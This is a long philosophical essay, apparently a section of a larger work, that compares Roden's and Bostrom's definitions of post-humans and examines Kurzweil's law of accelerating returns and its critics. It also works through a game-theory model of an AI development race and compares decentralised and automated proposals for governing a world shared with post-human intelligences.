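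A mining company leaves robots on an asteroid. Centuries after the company closes, they are still making their own spare parts and building more robots, and nothing they do serves anyone on Earth. They are the clearest post-humans of the three by Roden's definition, but they probably wouldn't meet Bostrom's. They have lasted far longer than any person, but Bostrom's idea of healthspan covers mental as well as physical health, and simple machines may have no mental life.

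The two definitions serve different purposes, so neither is wrong. Bostrom asks what would be good for people to become, so he picks out capacities that people have reason to want. Roden asks what might escape from human society, and the robots matter more to that question than the bookkeeper does.

### Can anyone judge a post-human life beforehand?

Bostrom believes we can judge some post-human lives in advance. He argues that the best judges of a capacity are people who already have a lot of it. Most healthy 90-year-olds want another year of life, and musically gifted people seem at least as eager to improve as everyone else. He considers it implausible that gains would stop being worthwhile exactly where the present human range ends. He accepts that some post-human lives would be wretched.

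His evidence also shows that people are bad at judging lives they have not lived. Many able-bodied people believe they would rather die than be paraplegic, yet most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not accept any shorter life in exchange for excellent health, and the people answering on their behalf had expected them to give up much more time. These mistakes were about other human beings, and in *Transhumanist Values* Bostrom himself compares us with chimpanzees, who cannot understand what it is like to be human.

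Roden starts from that difficulty. In his view, we face a "posthuman impasse". Our technology might lead to post-humans, so we have a duty to assess that outcome, which he calls accounting for it. But post-humans might be too different from us for us to assess. Leaving them out of our calculations for that reason, which he calls discounting, is irresponsible. His 2010 article *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* raises the same dilemma for transhumanists, whose principles of personal autonomy and liberal freedom might not apply to radically non-human beings.

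He proposes the following way out:

1. Nobody can work out from present conditions what a disconnection would produce. People can only let the process run and see.
2. Post-humans need not be incomprehensible for ever. Once some exist, people may be able to study them, perhaps with the help of intermediate beings who can think in both formats.
3. So we may be in a better position to judge post-human lives after a disconnection has occurred.
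4. Since we have an interest in judging them, we have an interest in making post-humans, or in becoming post-human ourselves where this would help us to understand them.

Roden's claim that nobody can know beforehand what post-humans would be like is too strong. He supports it partly by pointing out that his definition leaves their nature open, but we can sometimes find out in other ways what a definition leaves open. The definition of an emigrant, for example, leaves open whether he can cook, but his neighbours may know. Engineers who designed a particular self-maintaining machine would know a good deal about it before they released it, though they might be badly wrong about its descendants. We can also say more about Bostrom's healthy 170-year-old, who invents new forms of art, than about a being that has no beliefs.

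It is also unclear who would judge the result afterwards. A person who becomes post-human and approves of the result may have gained knowledge that the rest of us lack, or the procedure may simply have made her approve, as a drug might make people love taking it. Someone who remained human could not easily tell which had happened.

### Whether ignorance is a reason to make them

Even if Roden is right that we can judge post-humans only by making some, it doesn't follow that we should make them. He says that we ought to assess post-human outcomes so that we can bring about the good ones and avoid the bad ones, but if we can judge post-humans only after making them, the assessment comes too late for that.

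Roden could reply that the first disconnection would teach people how to handle later ones, since an event nobody could have predicted the first time may be predictable the second time. That would be a good argument for a small trial, but a trial is safe only while people can control or reverse it. A being that people control in a laboratory is not yet acting outside the Wide Human, so the trial would start to test disconnection only at about the point when the experimenters could no longer stop it.

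Curiosity about what lies beyond human experience is a more attractive reason. In *What is transhumanism*, Bostrom argues that there may be something very precious outside the human sphere, and that this is a reason to find the means to explore it. In his 2008 essay he imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge tells them about the plains, forests and sea beyond it, and suggests that such a large area probably contains great riches. It probably contains great dangers as well, and the tribe cannot know from its size alone which they will meet first. They can at least send out a scout and wait for him to return, whereas people who release self-replicating machines may be unable to reverse what they have done.

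Complete ignorance therefore supports neither making post-humans nor forbidding them for ever. If making them is irreversible and people would lose little by waiting, ignorance supports waiting, because they can still go ahead later. How much they would lose is a separate question, and someone with a fatal illness might answer it differently from a healthy 20-year-old.

Roden considers a stricter objection based on the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to do something potentially harmful. He answers that a rule against everything with uncertain long-term effects would forbid nearly all decisions about technology, including decisions to give up a technology. A reasonable rule would require some evidence of possible harm, and he expects none to appear until a technology is on the verge of causing a disconnection. The nineteenth-century logicians George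 Boole and Gottlob Frege, for example, could not have foreseen how computer programming would affect the world. He concludes that we must put ourselves in a position to recognise the danger.

This is a good argument for continuing research, but only up to the threshold. If evidence becomes available there, people could look at it and stop. Raus thinks they would probably notice too late, and might not realise they were crossing the threshold until they were already past it. That is a serious practical worry, but it gives people a reason to stay further back from the threshold, at least where they can see one.

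Roden's published conclusion is milder than one he had announced earlier. In the abstract *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden wrote that anything short of a commitment to engineering post-humans was an uninformed rejection of their value. He also preferred becoming post-human to watching others do so, because those who changed might be able to shape post-human life. In the chapter he concludes that trying to make post-humans is compatible with reasonable precaution. This is easier to defend, because people can decline to make something without rejecting its value. A couple who decide against having children, for example, have not decided that those children's lives would have been bad.

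### What people can judge in advance

The abstract also includes the argument that precaution makes sense only if we know the worst case, which we cannot know for post-humans. But we know of one outcome that is bad enough to justify precaution. If post-humans killed everyone, several billion people would die, almost all of them against their will. We can tell that this would be terrible for the victims without knowing anything about the post-humans' inner lives.

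Roden concedes that some disconnections could be very bad for humans, but says we cannot assume that a world with post-humans and no humans would be worse than a world with humans and no post-humans. That may be true, but it concerns the value of the whole world, and people also have claims of their own. A developer who burns down an occupied block of flats cannot excuse himself by saying that nobody yet knows how good the new building will be. Successionists, who want AI to replace humanity even at humanity's expense, would have to explain why people's claims do not count.

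To protect post-humans themselves, Searle suggests that people permit only those who would suffer less than we do, since we know from experience that suffering is bad. He fears that military or corporate competition will produce the actual post-humans, because that is where the most money is. The standard is harder to apply to the beings with no sense of self that Roden considers possible, because it might make no sense to ask how life was going for them. It would still apply to any post-human that could suffer, and designers who could not tell whether one could suffer would have a reason not to build it. Searle also complains that Roden gives no guidance on regulating existential risks, and doubts that Roden's openness to every path is compatible with democratic limits on technology. The complaint about risk is fair, and the example of extinction shows that some guidance is possible even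 if Roden is right about how little we know.

### What a planner would have to authorise

Roden's later work makes the planner's task harder. He imagines a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the power to make more. If nobody can infer mental states from physical ones, this agent could never tell how a change would affect its beliefs or desires, so it would have no use for those concepts. People might not recognise it as an agent at all. Roden uses this example to argue that no theory of agency fits every agent, and that we therefore have no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred, though he does not claim that a hyperplastic agent is possible. But if people cannot tell that post-humans have arrived, they cannot follow his earlier advice to judge them after they arrive.

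He also concludes that no state could settle the matter through ordinary politics. The best time to decide would be after post-humans existed, when people would know what they were deciding about. But by then the decision would already have been made, and the change might have altered who had a say in it. Unaltered humans voting alone would lack the relevant experience, but if altered humans or post-humans also voted, the electorate would be partly a result of the policy being voted on.

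People alive now can still decide which risks they will accept for themselves. They are a definite group who would bear the danger, and they can refuse a project that might kill them. Roden's "we" obscures this, because the engineers with an interest in finding out what post-humans are like may be a few hundred people, while the risk falls on everyone. But refusing is easier to justify than giving permission. A planner who asks the public to approve making post-humans can describe the technology, the cost and the known ways people might die. On Roden's account, she cannot tell them whether the lives they are authorising would be worth living, and if those lives turn out not to be, they may be unable to withdraw their approval.

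## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the question of who acts

Roden thinks people can only let technology run and see what it produces. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose work led to the flatbed scanner and a reading machine for blind people, thinks he can predict what will happen. He expects machines to match human beings by 2029 and people to merge with machines by 2045. He bases these predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which technological progress keeps speeding up in a regular and predictable way. Some critics doubt the dates. Others object more to the idea that so large a change could follow from a law, as if nobody decided on it.

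### The law and the dates

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, he argues, each stage provides better tools for producing the next, so the stages come ever faster. In a piece for the website Edge, he gave the example that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, but fifty years later they only had to choose some high-level parameters, and a computer worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. Kurzweil also describes a second feedback, in which more money goes into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows. He calls this double exponential growth.

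He accepts that no single method can keep this up. Each follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off. But he argues that when one method reaches its limit, another takes over. In computing he counts five so far: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 United States census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

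His main evidence is a graph of the instructions per second that a thousand dollars would buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He estimated the capacity of a human brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. By extending the curve, he concluded that a thousand dollars would buy the computing capacity of one brain in about 2023 and of ten billion brains in about 2049.

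Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, so that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure comes from counting each decade at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then counts as 20 years, the second as 40, and the last as 10,240, for a total of 20,460.

Kurzweil calls enough hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for a mind. He expected the software to come largely from copying the design of the brain, with the help of robots the size of blood cells that would scan it from inside by about 2030. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* first gave 2029 as the year by which a machine would pass a basic version of the Turing test by convincing people that it was human. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a stronger version, in which AI will by then "do everything that any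 human being can do", and his prediction that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he kept the date of 2045 but predicted a much smaller extension of our minds, "many millions-fold".

Kurzweil's singularity differs somewhat from Vinge's. Kurzweil says growth will remain finite and will look like a break in history only to people who have not merged with the technology. He also thinks we can already say meaningful things about life afterwards. Above all, he expects civilisation to remain human, even though most of its intelligence will no longer be biological.

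### What drives the change, and what people decide

Kurzweil's 2001 statement of the law attributes almost everything to evolution, processes, returns and paradigms. It refers to people only by implication, where he writes that "greater resources are deployed". Kurzweil (2004) mentions people explicitly in a shorter version, *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, where he writes that evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create more. He knows that inventors and companies do the work. He writes that every point on his graphs represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he finds it remarkable that such chaotic activity produces such smooth curves. Similarly, nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the pressure of the whole gas is easy to predict.

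But molecules cannot read a forecast and change course, and people can. The simple mathematical model in the 2001 essay shows where this matters. It has two parts:

- The power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them.
- That knowledge grows each year in proportion to the power of computers multiplied by the amount spent on computing.

Kurzweil's equations give double exponential growth because he assumes that spending grows exponentially. (The solution he prints grows more slowly, because its exponent contains the square of time, but this looks like a slip in the algebra and doesn't affect the argument.) If spending stayed level, the same equations would give only ordinary exponential growth, and if spending stopped, growth would stop too. So in his own model, whoever controls the spending controls the pace. In practice too, as Thorstad pointed out, chips kept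 improving on schedule only because the industry kept putting more money and staff into research.

Kurzweil's critics say that people are missing from his model, meaning that it contains no board, investor or parliament that sets the spending. Kurzweil could answer that no single one of them controls total spending, because if one company stopped, others would carry on. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how companies behave, which a law of evolution cannot establish.

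In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) compares inventing to surfing, because an inventor has to catch the wave at the right moment. A surfer can choose when to paddle but cannot influence the wave. Kurzweil does leave people some choices, and the book has sections on defensive technologies, regulation, and giving up technologies broadly or selectively. He had already rejected computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish certain dangerous technologies altogether. Individuals could also remain unenhanced. For them, he expects superhuman intelligences to act as "transcendent servants" who would need only a trivial part of their powers to satisfy every human wish.

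In Kurzweil's account, people don't decide whether any of this happens. He wrote in 2001 that progress "will literally get out of our control" and that we will lose the illusion that we have our hand on the plug. Life with such servants might be very comfortable, but people couldn't dismiss them and so would depend on their continued goodwill.

### Whether the forecast is false

Kurzweil's critics make three charges, often together: that the forecast is false, that it hides who decides, and that it serves the people who make it. Any one of these could be true without the others. A forecast that omits who makes the decisions can still be accurate, and so can one that benefits the forecaster, just as a dentist who will be paid for a filling can be right that the tooth needs it.

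Kurzweil's forecasts about computing have held up well so far. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book, says computing power grew 20 quadrillion times over 80 years. The curve he fitted in 2001 gives about 120 quadrillion times for 1944 to 2024. Actual growth was therefore about a sixth of what he predicted, a shortfall of fewer than three doublings out of 57. His date for the Turing test, which many people thought preposterous in 1999, now looks too cautious if anything. Kurzweil notes that by 2024 a machine had to hide some of its abilities to pass as human. His stronger claim about 2029 still has three years to run.

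Kurzweil's predictions have been less accurate where progress depends on more than computing. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson guessed that in fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that scientists had already achieved this in mice by blocking a gene, and wrote that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years. None were available by 2015. A drug that works in mice has to go through years of human trials, and it may not work in people.

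Davis (2021) argues in *Whose Singularity?* that futurists keep postponing their predictions, and compares them with Harold Camping, an evangelist who recalculated the date of the apocalypse when the world did not end in May 2011. The criticism is fair to the field as a whole, since people have promised human-level machines within about twenty years since the 1940s, but not to Kurzweil, who has kept to 2029 since 1999 and to 2045 since 2005.

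Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, makes a better objection, which is that it makes no sense to say that technology is accelerating because there is no such thing as technology in general, only many particular technologies. Some lines of research speed up while others stall or disappear. Carrico mentions nuclear power, which was supposed to become too cheap to meter, and the paperless office. His objection doesn't undermine Kurzweil's graph of computers, which measures something definite. But it is a strong objection to Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress, because nobody has explained how to add up anaesthetics, container ships and the World Wide Web to get a number of years.

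Carrico was less successful as a forecaster. He wrote that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, was no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI soon than a pile of abacuses was. Kurzweil agrees that chips are not enough. But Carrico also wrote that AI's champions had always failed, and that claim is hard to maintain now that Anthropic reports that its own model leads a quarter of the company's AI research.

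The forecast is therefore fairly good for computing and doubtful for medicine, and nobody yet knows whether people will merge with machines by 2045. This record is too mixed to show that Kurzweil is simply wrong or to support a general law of technology.

### Whether it hides who decides

Even if every date were right, readers might still conclude that nobody had a choice. Davis calls this belief technological determinism, the view that technology is the main cause of social change and develops by itself, beyond human control. He finds it among both pessimists and enthusiasts, since both tend to assume that general AI is coming whatever anyone does. He starts from the view that people make technologies for particular purposes, so we should ask whose purposes they are.

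Carrico borrows a point from C. S. Lewis, who wrote in *The Abolition of Man* that man's power over nature is really the power of some people, who may or may not let others benefit from it. Carrico similarly argues that progress is always towards some end, and that people disagree about ends. If someone proposes to "enhance" human beings, we can ask who would be enhanced, for what purpose and what would be lost. A drug that makes a soldier fearless may also make him a worse father. Futurists who say that enhancement is simply coming obscure this disagreement, and Carrico thinks this usually helps people whose aims would be unpopular if stated openly.

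In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that "cutting humans out of the loop of AI development" will bring stunning rates of progress. Someone would have to decide to do that, perhaps a manager who thinks the engineers who check the code are too slow, or a board that approves the manager's plan. According to The New Republic, the book shows a general lack of suspicion about the motives of companies and states. The magazine also reports that Kurzweil was disappointed that Meta had halted work on a device that turned brain waves into language. Meta's decision is a small but useful counterexample, because a company was working on one of the advances he predicts and chose to stop.

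The philosopher Alfred Nordmann uses the phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" for arguments that begin with what would happen if a technology ever became possible and end by treating those consequences as a present emergency. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and applied his phrase to warnings that AI could cause human extinction. They found many bold claims in these papers but little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

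The same thing can happen with hopes. In 2001 Kurzweil presented the necessary hardware as only one condition for human-level machines. In 2005 he wrote that "we are now in the early stages of this transition", as if the other conditions had been met. Acting on an "if" can still be reasonable, since a town has to build its flood defences before it knows whether a flood will come. Nordmann's complaint is fair when people drop the "if", because the townspeople can then no longer argue about how likely the flood is or whether to spend the money on a hospital instead.

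When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". O'Sullivan also has the most concrete evidence that particular people decide how AI develops. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. Many employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who went with him. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

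Kurzweil's critics are right that he obscures who decides, and this criticism doesn't depend on his dates being wrong. Leaving individuals out is not itself a fault, since forecasts of totals normally do so. A demographer can predict how many children will be born next year without naming the parents. But nobody uses her forecast to tell a couple that they have no choice about having a child. Kurzweil comes close to doing that when he moves from what companies will probably do to what nobody can prevent.

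### Whether it serves those who make it

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) describes speculation as part of how the AI industry does business. Terms such as AGI and singularity are vague, so a company can make large claims that are hard to disprove. Grba thinks the industry has followed the slogan "fake it till you make it" and built a "culture of overstating and overpromising". Research institutes with ties to companies help by studying the hazards of imagined systems, and the press spreads the most sensational claims. He also doubts that technology companies would share the benefits of a singularity with everyone, given how they behave now.

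O'Sullivan explains that always placing human-level AI five to twenty years away could be useful, because the date is close enough to justify a huge investment now but too distant for anyone to be held responsible for the forecast. He adds that investors would keep the profits if the forecast came true, while the public would bear much of the cost of energy-hungry data centres if it didn't.

Davis goes much further, arguing that the promise of a singularity helps corporations to become the highest authority in society. They owe their legal existence to states and have many of the rights of citizens with few of the duties. They can also outlive everyone who works for them. If they own the AI systems that people need for work, conversation and politics, they will be able to make decisions that no electorate can reverse. Following the German jurist Carl Schmitt, Davis calls such a monopoly over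 the final decision "sovereignty". He suggests that some corporations are already preparing to escape from states, and mentions Google's self-sufficient barges, the investor Peter Thiel's support for artificial islands outside any country's territory, and research into private city-states.

These are weak examples. A plan for an island does not create a country, and states can still tax, regulate or dissolve companies. Davis also argues that the people in charge want to live for ever. That may be true of some of them, but a wish for immortality doesn't show that a project is undemocratic. His best point is a question he would like the public to ask those in charge: "Who even asked you to put on this show?" The question applies equally to companies with and without their own islands.

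To show that the forecast serves the people who make it, a critic would need to establish who gains from it and whether they gain because others believe it. An investor, for example, might have put money into OpenAI simply because it had a popular product. Having an interest in a forecast does not prove that someone is insincere, either. When Davis was writing, Kurzweil was a director of engineering at Google, so he had an obvious interest in optimism about AI. But he had published the 2029 date in 1999, when Google was about a year old. The charge is therefore more convincing against companies that raise money by promising AGI than against Kurzweil.

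### Wood's objection from inside the movement

David Wood, a futurist who takes the singularity seriously, accepts much of this criticism. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, he lists common mistakes among enthusiasts, which he calls the "Singularity Shadow". They include determinism, meaning the belief that the date is already fixed and that we already know whether the result will be good, as well as hype, complacency about risk and fundamentalist opposition to regulation. But he argues that critics are wrong to ignore the singularity because of these mistakes, since bad arguments from some supporters don't weaken the case for it.

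Wood is right about this, and his reply works against anyone who treats evidence of hype as evidence that superintelligence is impossible. It does not fully answer Carrico or O'Sullivan, whose main concern is who gets to decide. Here Wood is closer to them than to Kurzweil. On his blog, he writes that people should "harness acceleration, rather than being its slave". He warns of an "Oligarch Control Problem" as well as the problem of controlling AI, and says both will be far easier to solve before a singularity, because "once the singularity arrives, leverage is gone". In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, he proposes rules for steering fast-changing technologies, which implies that he thinks steering is possible.

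He is less fair about the critics' motives. He suggests that many of them deny the singularity because they fear death or want to believe that the human mind is too special for a machine to match. Davis similarly traces supporters' interest in the singularity to a desire for immortality. Both could be right about some people, but nearly everyone fears death, so that fear can hardly explain why the two sides disagree.

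### Why a race is hard to stop even though people choose every step

Vinge's explanation of why development might continue even if nobody wanted it to requires only competitors, not a law of evolution. Suppose two firms, A and B, are developing the same powerful AI system, and each can either slow down to test it or race ahead. The invented numbers below show how good each result would be for each firm, with A's number first. Only their ranking matters at this stage.

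| | Firm B slows down | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing, because it then captures the market. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down. Economists call it a collective-action problem when individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

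The managers of both firms choose to race, and they could have chosen otherwise. But if only one firm slows down, it loses out and the race goes on. This makes the claim that nobody can stop partly true, and it is a serious reply to critics who point out that people make the decisions. O'Sullivan describes how AI companies justify their speed by pointing to less careful rivals, or to China, and calls this logic paranoid. If the table is roughly accurate, the logic is not paranoid, at least for a single firm.

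The race may still be avoidable. Suppose a government imposes a 2-point fine on any firm that races. If B slows down, A now gets 3 by slowing down and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and nothing by racing. Both firms will therefore slow down, even if their managers are as greedy as before. O'Sullivan's proposals could have a similar effect. He suggests, for example, requiring developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it, and limiting the most dangerous research through international agreements. The hard part is applying such rules to every competitor, including those in other countries, and detecting anyone who cheats.

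A real race may also differ from the table. If an untested system is likely to ruin the firm that builds it, racing may be worse than slowing down even when the other firm races. If both firms value a good reputation enough, each may be happy to slow down if it can trust the other to do the same. In that case, they need reliable information more than fines. Kurzweil's curve would look equally smooth in all of these cases until somebody changed course, so we cannot use it to determine which one we are in.

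The table suggests a way to test a company's claim that it is racing only because its rivals are. If the claim is true, the company should welcome a rule that binds every company, since it would get 3 instead of 2. If it opposes every such rule, it may think the rules would not work, or it may prefer the race because it expects to win.

The table does not include the public. If two firms agreed to slow down, they would solve their own problem, but the agreement might benefit only them. They might use the extra time to make the system safer, or to keep prices high and other firms out. Everyone else would still have no say in whether the firms should build the system.

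## Proposals for many post-human intelligences without a central planner

Kurzweil describes a change that nobody controls. In *A World of Views* (2014), Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum think that nobody can control it, and they see this as an advantage. They want humans, machines and mixtures of the two to live by many different sets of values with no government above them. The sociologist James Hughes would keep government, but automate most of it and give citizens the tools to watch it. He also wants the public to plan the economy.

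### Expansion instead of explosion

Veitas and Weinbaum, who worked at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, replace Good's intelligence explosion with an "intelligence expansion" that began about 2.5 million years ago with the first tools. People who understand their surroundings better can change them more, and the changed surroundings create problems that take still better understanding to solve. Farming, for example, gave people a reliable supply of food, so settlements grew. Larger settlements needed storage, weather forecasts and a division of labour, and people learned more by working these out. Veitas and Weinbaum use "singularity" to mean this whole process, in which intelligence gradually moves beyond the limits of biology, rather than a single event.

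Veitas and Weinbaum do not contradict Good, because an expansion can include sudden explosions as well as slow growth. Their claim is less likely to be wrong than his, but it is also less useful to a planner, who needs to know whether she has two years to prepare or two hundred.

The published abstract of *A World of Views* adds that people should stop thinking of humans and machines as "us and them", to make conflict less likely. This is plausible where each side might attack only because it expects the other to, but it would help less if both sides were competing for something scarce. Not every contributor to the volume containing the essay was so hopeful. The chapter list in Heylighen's (2015) announcement, *Book "The End of the Beginning" finally published!*, also includes Hugo de Garis's "How Will the Artilect War Start?"

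### Worldviews as experiments

The case for having no central planner is that prediction fails. Veitas and Weinbaum argue that the world is becoming faster and more connected, and that people's expectations increasingly alter what they are trying to predict. For example, if traders sell a share because they expect its price to fall, the price falls. A government that relies on forecasts will then make bad decisions, and if everything depends on that government, its mistakes will spread everywhere.

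They take their alternative from the writer Nassim Taleb, who calls a system "antifragile" if it benefits from shocks. Their main example is evolution, which tries many variations with little at stake in each, drops the failures and copies the successes. Similarly, a ship lost at sea might do better to send small boats in several directions than to commit to a single course.

The experiments in Veitas and Weinbaum's scheme are worldviews, which are ways of seeing oneself and the world, with the values that go with them. A person, a company or a city can hold one. Veitas and Weinbaum want worldviews to be modular, so that people can replace one part and keep the rest, and open, so that people can learn from rivals. A religious farming village, for instance, might copy its neighbours' way of settling debts but keep its sabbath. Only that village suffers if the method fails, and others can adopt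 it if it works.

This is a good argument against a single plan for the whole world, but some failures do not stay local. Veitas and Weinbaum themselves write that one person of modest means could build a nuclear device or a lethal biological agent. Bostrom's fear of catastrophe leads him to the opposite policy. According to Goertzel's (2015) summary in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wants heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps a small set of government-approved researchers.

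The comparison with evolution also leaves out the experience of those who fail. Veitas and Weinbaum admit that many of the boats may not return, and that their scheme does not promise a peaceful and safe world for every individual. They say it does safeguard the expansion of intelligence. *Cognitive Development of the Web* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2015) treats that expansion as the measure of the greater good for individuals as well as groups, though the people in the lost boats might disagree.

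### Distributed social governance

Veitas and Weinbaum call their replacement for the state "distributed social governance". It has these main parts:

- Groups with a shared worldview take the place of nation states. Anyone can join several groups and leave them easily.
- Members pay for what they support. Someone who wants to send astronauts to Mars contributes money or work to that project, and no government spends taxes on it.
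- People, machines and mixed organisations form temporary coalitions to run things. If one coalition collapses, others that overlap with it take over its work.
- A common platform lets all of them communicate and maintains the conditions of abundance.

The rules would coordinate people without telling them what to value. Veitas and Weinbaum give "protecting the weak from the powerful" as one example of a value that the rules would not set.

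Their model is open-source software, which anyone may copy and improve. Eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 it ran about half of the world's web servers. For the transition, they recommend a "careful dissolution of the hubs of power" through digital currencies, online voting and local energy production. They expect states to either adapt or fall apart, though they acknowledge that states tend to preserve themselves.

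The scheme's legitimacy is meant to rest on actual consent, since people belong only to groups they have chosen. Veitas and Weinbaum accept that its institutions would lack the formal legitimacy of representative democracy. This may not matter much to members, but their consent does not bind their neighbours. For example, every member of a coalition may agree to dam a river without the consent of the village downstream.

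The absence of a state does not guarantee anything better either. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book in favour of governance through blockchains (shared digital records that no single party controls), lists drug cartels and paramilitaries as existing forms of post-state governance, though not good ones. In *Living Cognitive Society*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2016) again reject any central body or "trusted party". They call a system without one difficult to imagine and leave a full account of its governance to future research.

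### Hughes's automated democracy

Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, points out that a bureaucracy is already a kind of algorithm, because officials apply fixed rules to the facts on a form. He expects software to take over much of this work, and thinks it should. He does not want an AI ruler with a will of its own, and prefers machinery without consciousness that carries out what citizens decide. Citizens would need three things to stay in charge:

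- **Automated sousveillance**, meaning tools for watching the powerful from below. Kenyans, for example, have used the Ushahidi app to report election fraud and violence.
- **Automated deliberation**, meaning software that helps people to debate, organise and vote.
- **Cognitive enhancement**, at first through software and later through devices connected to the brain.

Hughes also insists on elections and the freedom to investigate, publish and associate. As paid work disappears, he would give everyone a basic income and replace markets with democratic planning.

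Hughes writes that the state is "withering", and notes that the share of Americans who work for the federal government, excluding the military, fell from 4.3% in the 1960s to 2%. But a smaller staff does not mean a weaker state, since a tax office that catches cheats with software may need fewer inspectors and have more power over taxpayers. Hughes also calls the replacement of human government by algorithms inevitable. The objection to Kurzweil's law applies here too, because governments can cancel software contracts. He does not think a good outcome is inevitable, however, and warns that the same tools could serve a dictatorship.

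Economists of the Austrian School argued long before this that no planner could combine information about supply, demand and prices as well as markets do. Hughes answers that Walmart already plans on a huge scale, with more than 11,000 stores and software that forecasts demand and reorders stock. This shows that computers can handle the quantity of information, but Walmart plans inside a market, where it can see what its suppliers charge elsewhere and loses customers if it plans badly.

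Hughes's own account of Soviet planning suggests a harder problem than a lack of computing power. Computers were scarce and plans took years, but the information that enterprises reported was also widely known to be useless, and faster computers do not stop people from exaggerating what they need.

### Two communities and one power plant

Suppose a geothermal plant produces 100 megawatts. Oldtown, a community of 50,000 unaltered people, needs 60 for its homes, farms and hospital. Newtown has 2,000 inhabitants who are post-human in Bostrom's sense and far more intelligent than anyone in Oldtown. Newtown could use all 100 for computing.

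Under distributed social governance, the two communities, perhaps with other interested parties, would negotiate terms that benefit both. What counts as a benefit depends on what would happen without a deal. Suppose Newtown could seize the plant and keep 80 megawatts, leaving Oldtown 20, but each side would lose the equivalent of 10 megawatts in the fight. Newtown would end up with 70 and Oldtown with 10. Newtown therefore has no reason to accept less than 70, while Oldtown gains from any offer above 10. If they agree on 80 and 20, both do better than by fighting, and Oldtown gets a third of what it needs.

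Nobody has a clear duty to enforce anything fairer. Other communities could refuse to trade with Newtown, which would work if Newtown needed them. Whoever ran the common platform could cut Newtown off, but would then be the central authority that Veitas and Weinbaum reject. They write that cooperation is optional beyond "the necessary support in the global platform of sustainability", so that support is apparently compulsory, but they do not explain who would collect it.

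*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) considers a similar world of many sovereign cultures, and a subsection by Aaron Aggarwal contrasts "monocultural takeover" with "meta-dystopian enclosure". Such a choice is hard for Oldtown, for example, because Newtown may take over without a strong authority, but an authority strong enough to stop Newtown could also trap everyone under its own rule.

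Oldtown's residents could change their worldview quickly, but they would still need heating. The comparison with open-source software fails here because programmers who dislike how a project is run can copy the code and start their own version while the original still works, but nobody can copy a power plant that way. Veitas and Weinbaum's best answer is the "Enernet", a network in which users produce, store and share their own energy. If Oldtown could generate 60 megawatts itself, it could leave the talks.

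In Hughes's scheme, voters would decide, as long as both communities belonged to the same state. He holds that allocating resources is "inescapably political", so software could inform the decision but not make it. Deliberation tools might help. Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports the economist Glen Weyl's praise for Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people what seemingly opposed views have in common. Polis might show that Oldtown needs most of its heat in winter and that Newtown can do most of its computing in summer.

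If they still disagreed, Oldtown would win the vote by 50,000 to 2,000. It might then take its 60 megawatts, or take all 100 out of spite, so Newtown would need protection as well. If Newtown's inhabitants were software, each could quickly make 30 copies of itself, giving Newtown 62,000 votes. Hughes gives no rule for counting copies.

The automated state would enforce the decision by controlling the supply, backed by courts and police. Hughes does not discuss whether Oldtown could secede. Oldtown can protect itself by exposing abuses and voting out the government, but this would help very little unless Newtown obeys the same government, in which case it would help a lot.

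### How much depends on abundance

Veitas and Weinbaum could reply that the dispute should not arise, because they expect technology to make energy, food and health care practically unlimited. Their argument requires only enough resources that aggressive competition no longer makes economic or political sense.

But how much is enough depends on what people want. If the plant produced 1,000 megawatts, the two communities would at first use only 160 between them. If Newtown's demand then doubled every two years, Newtown alone would need 1,600 after eight years, more than the whole plant could supply. Demand for computing may not level off under a scheme meant to keep intelligence expanding without limit.

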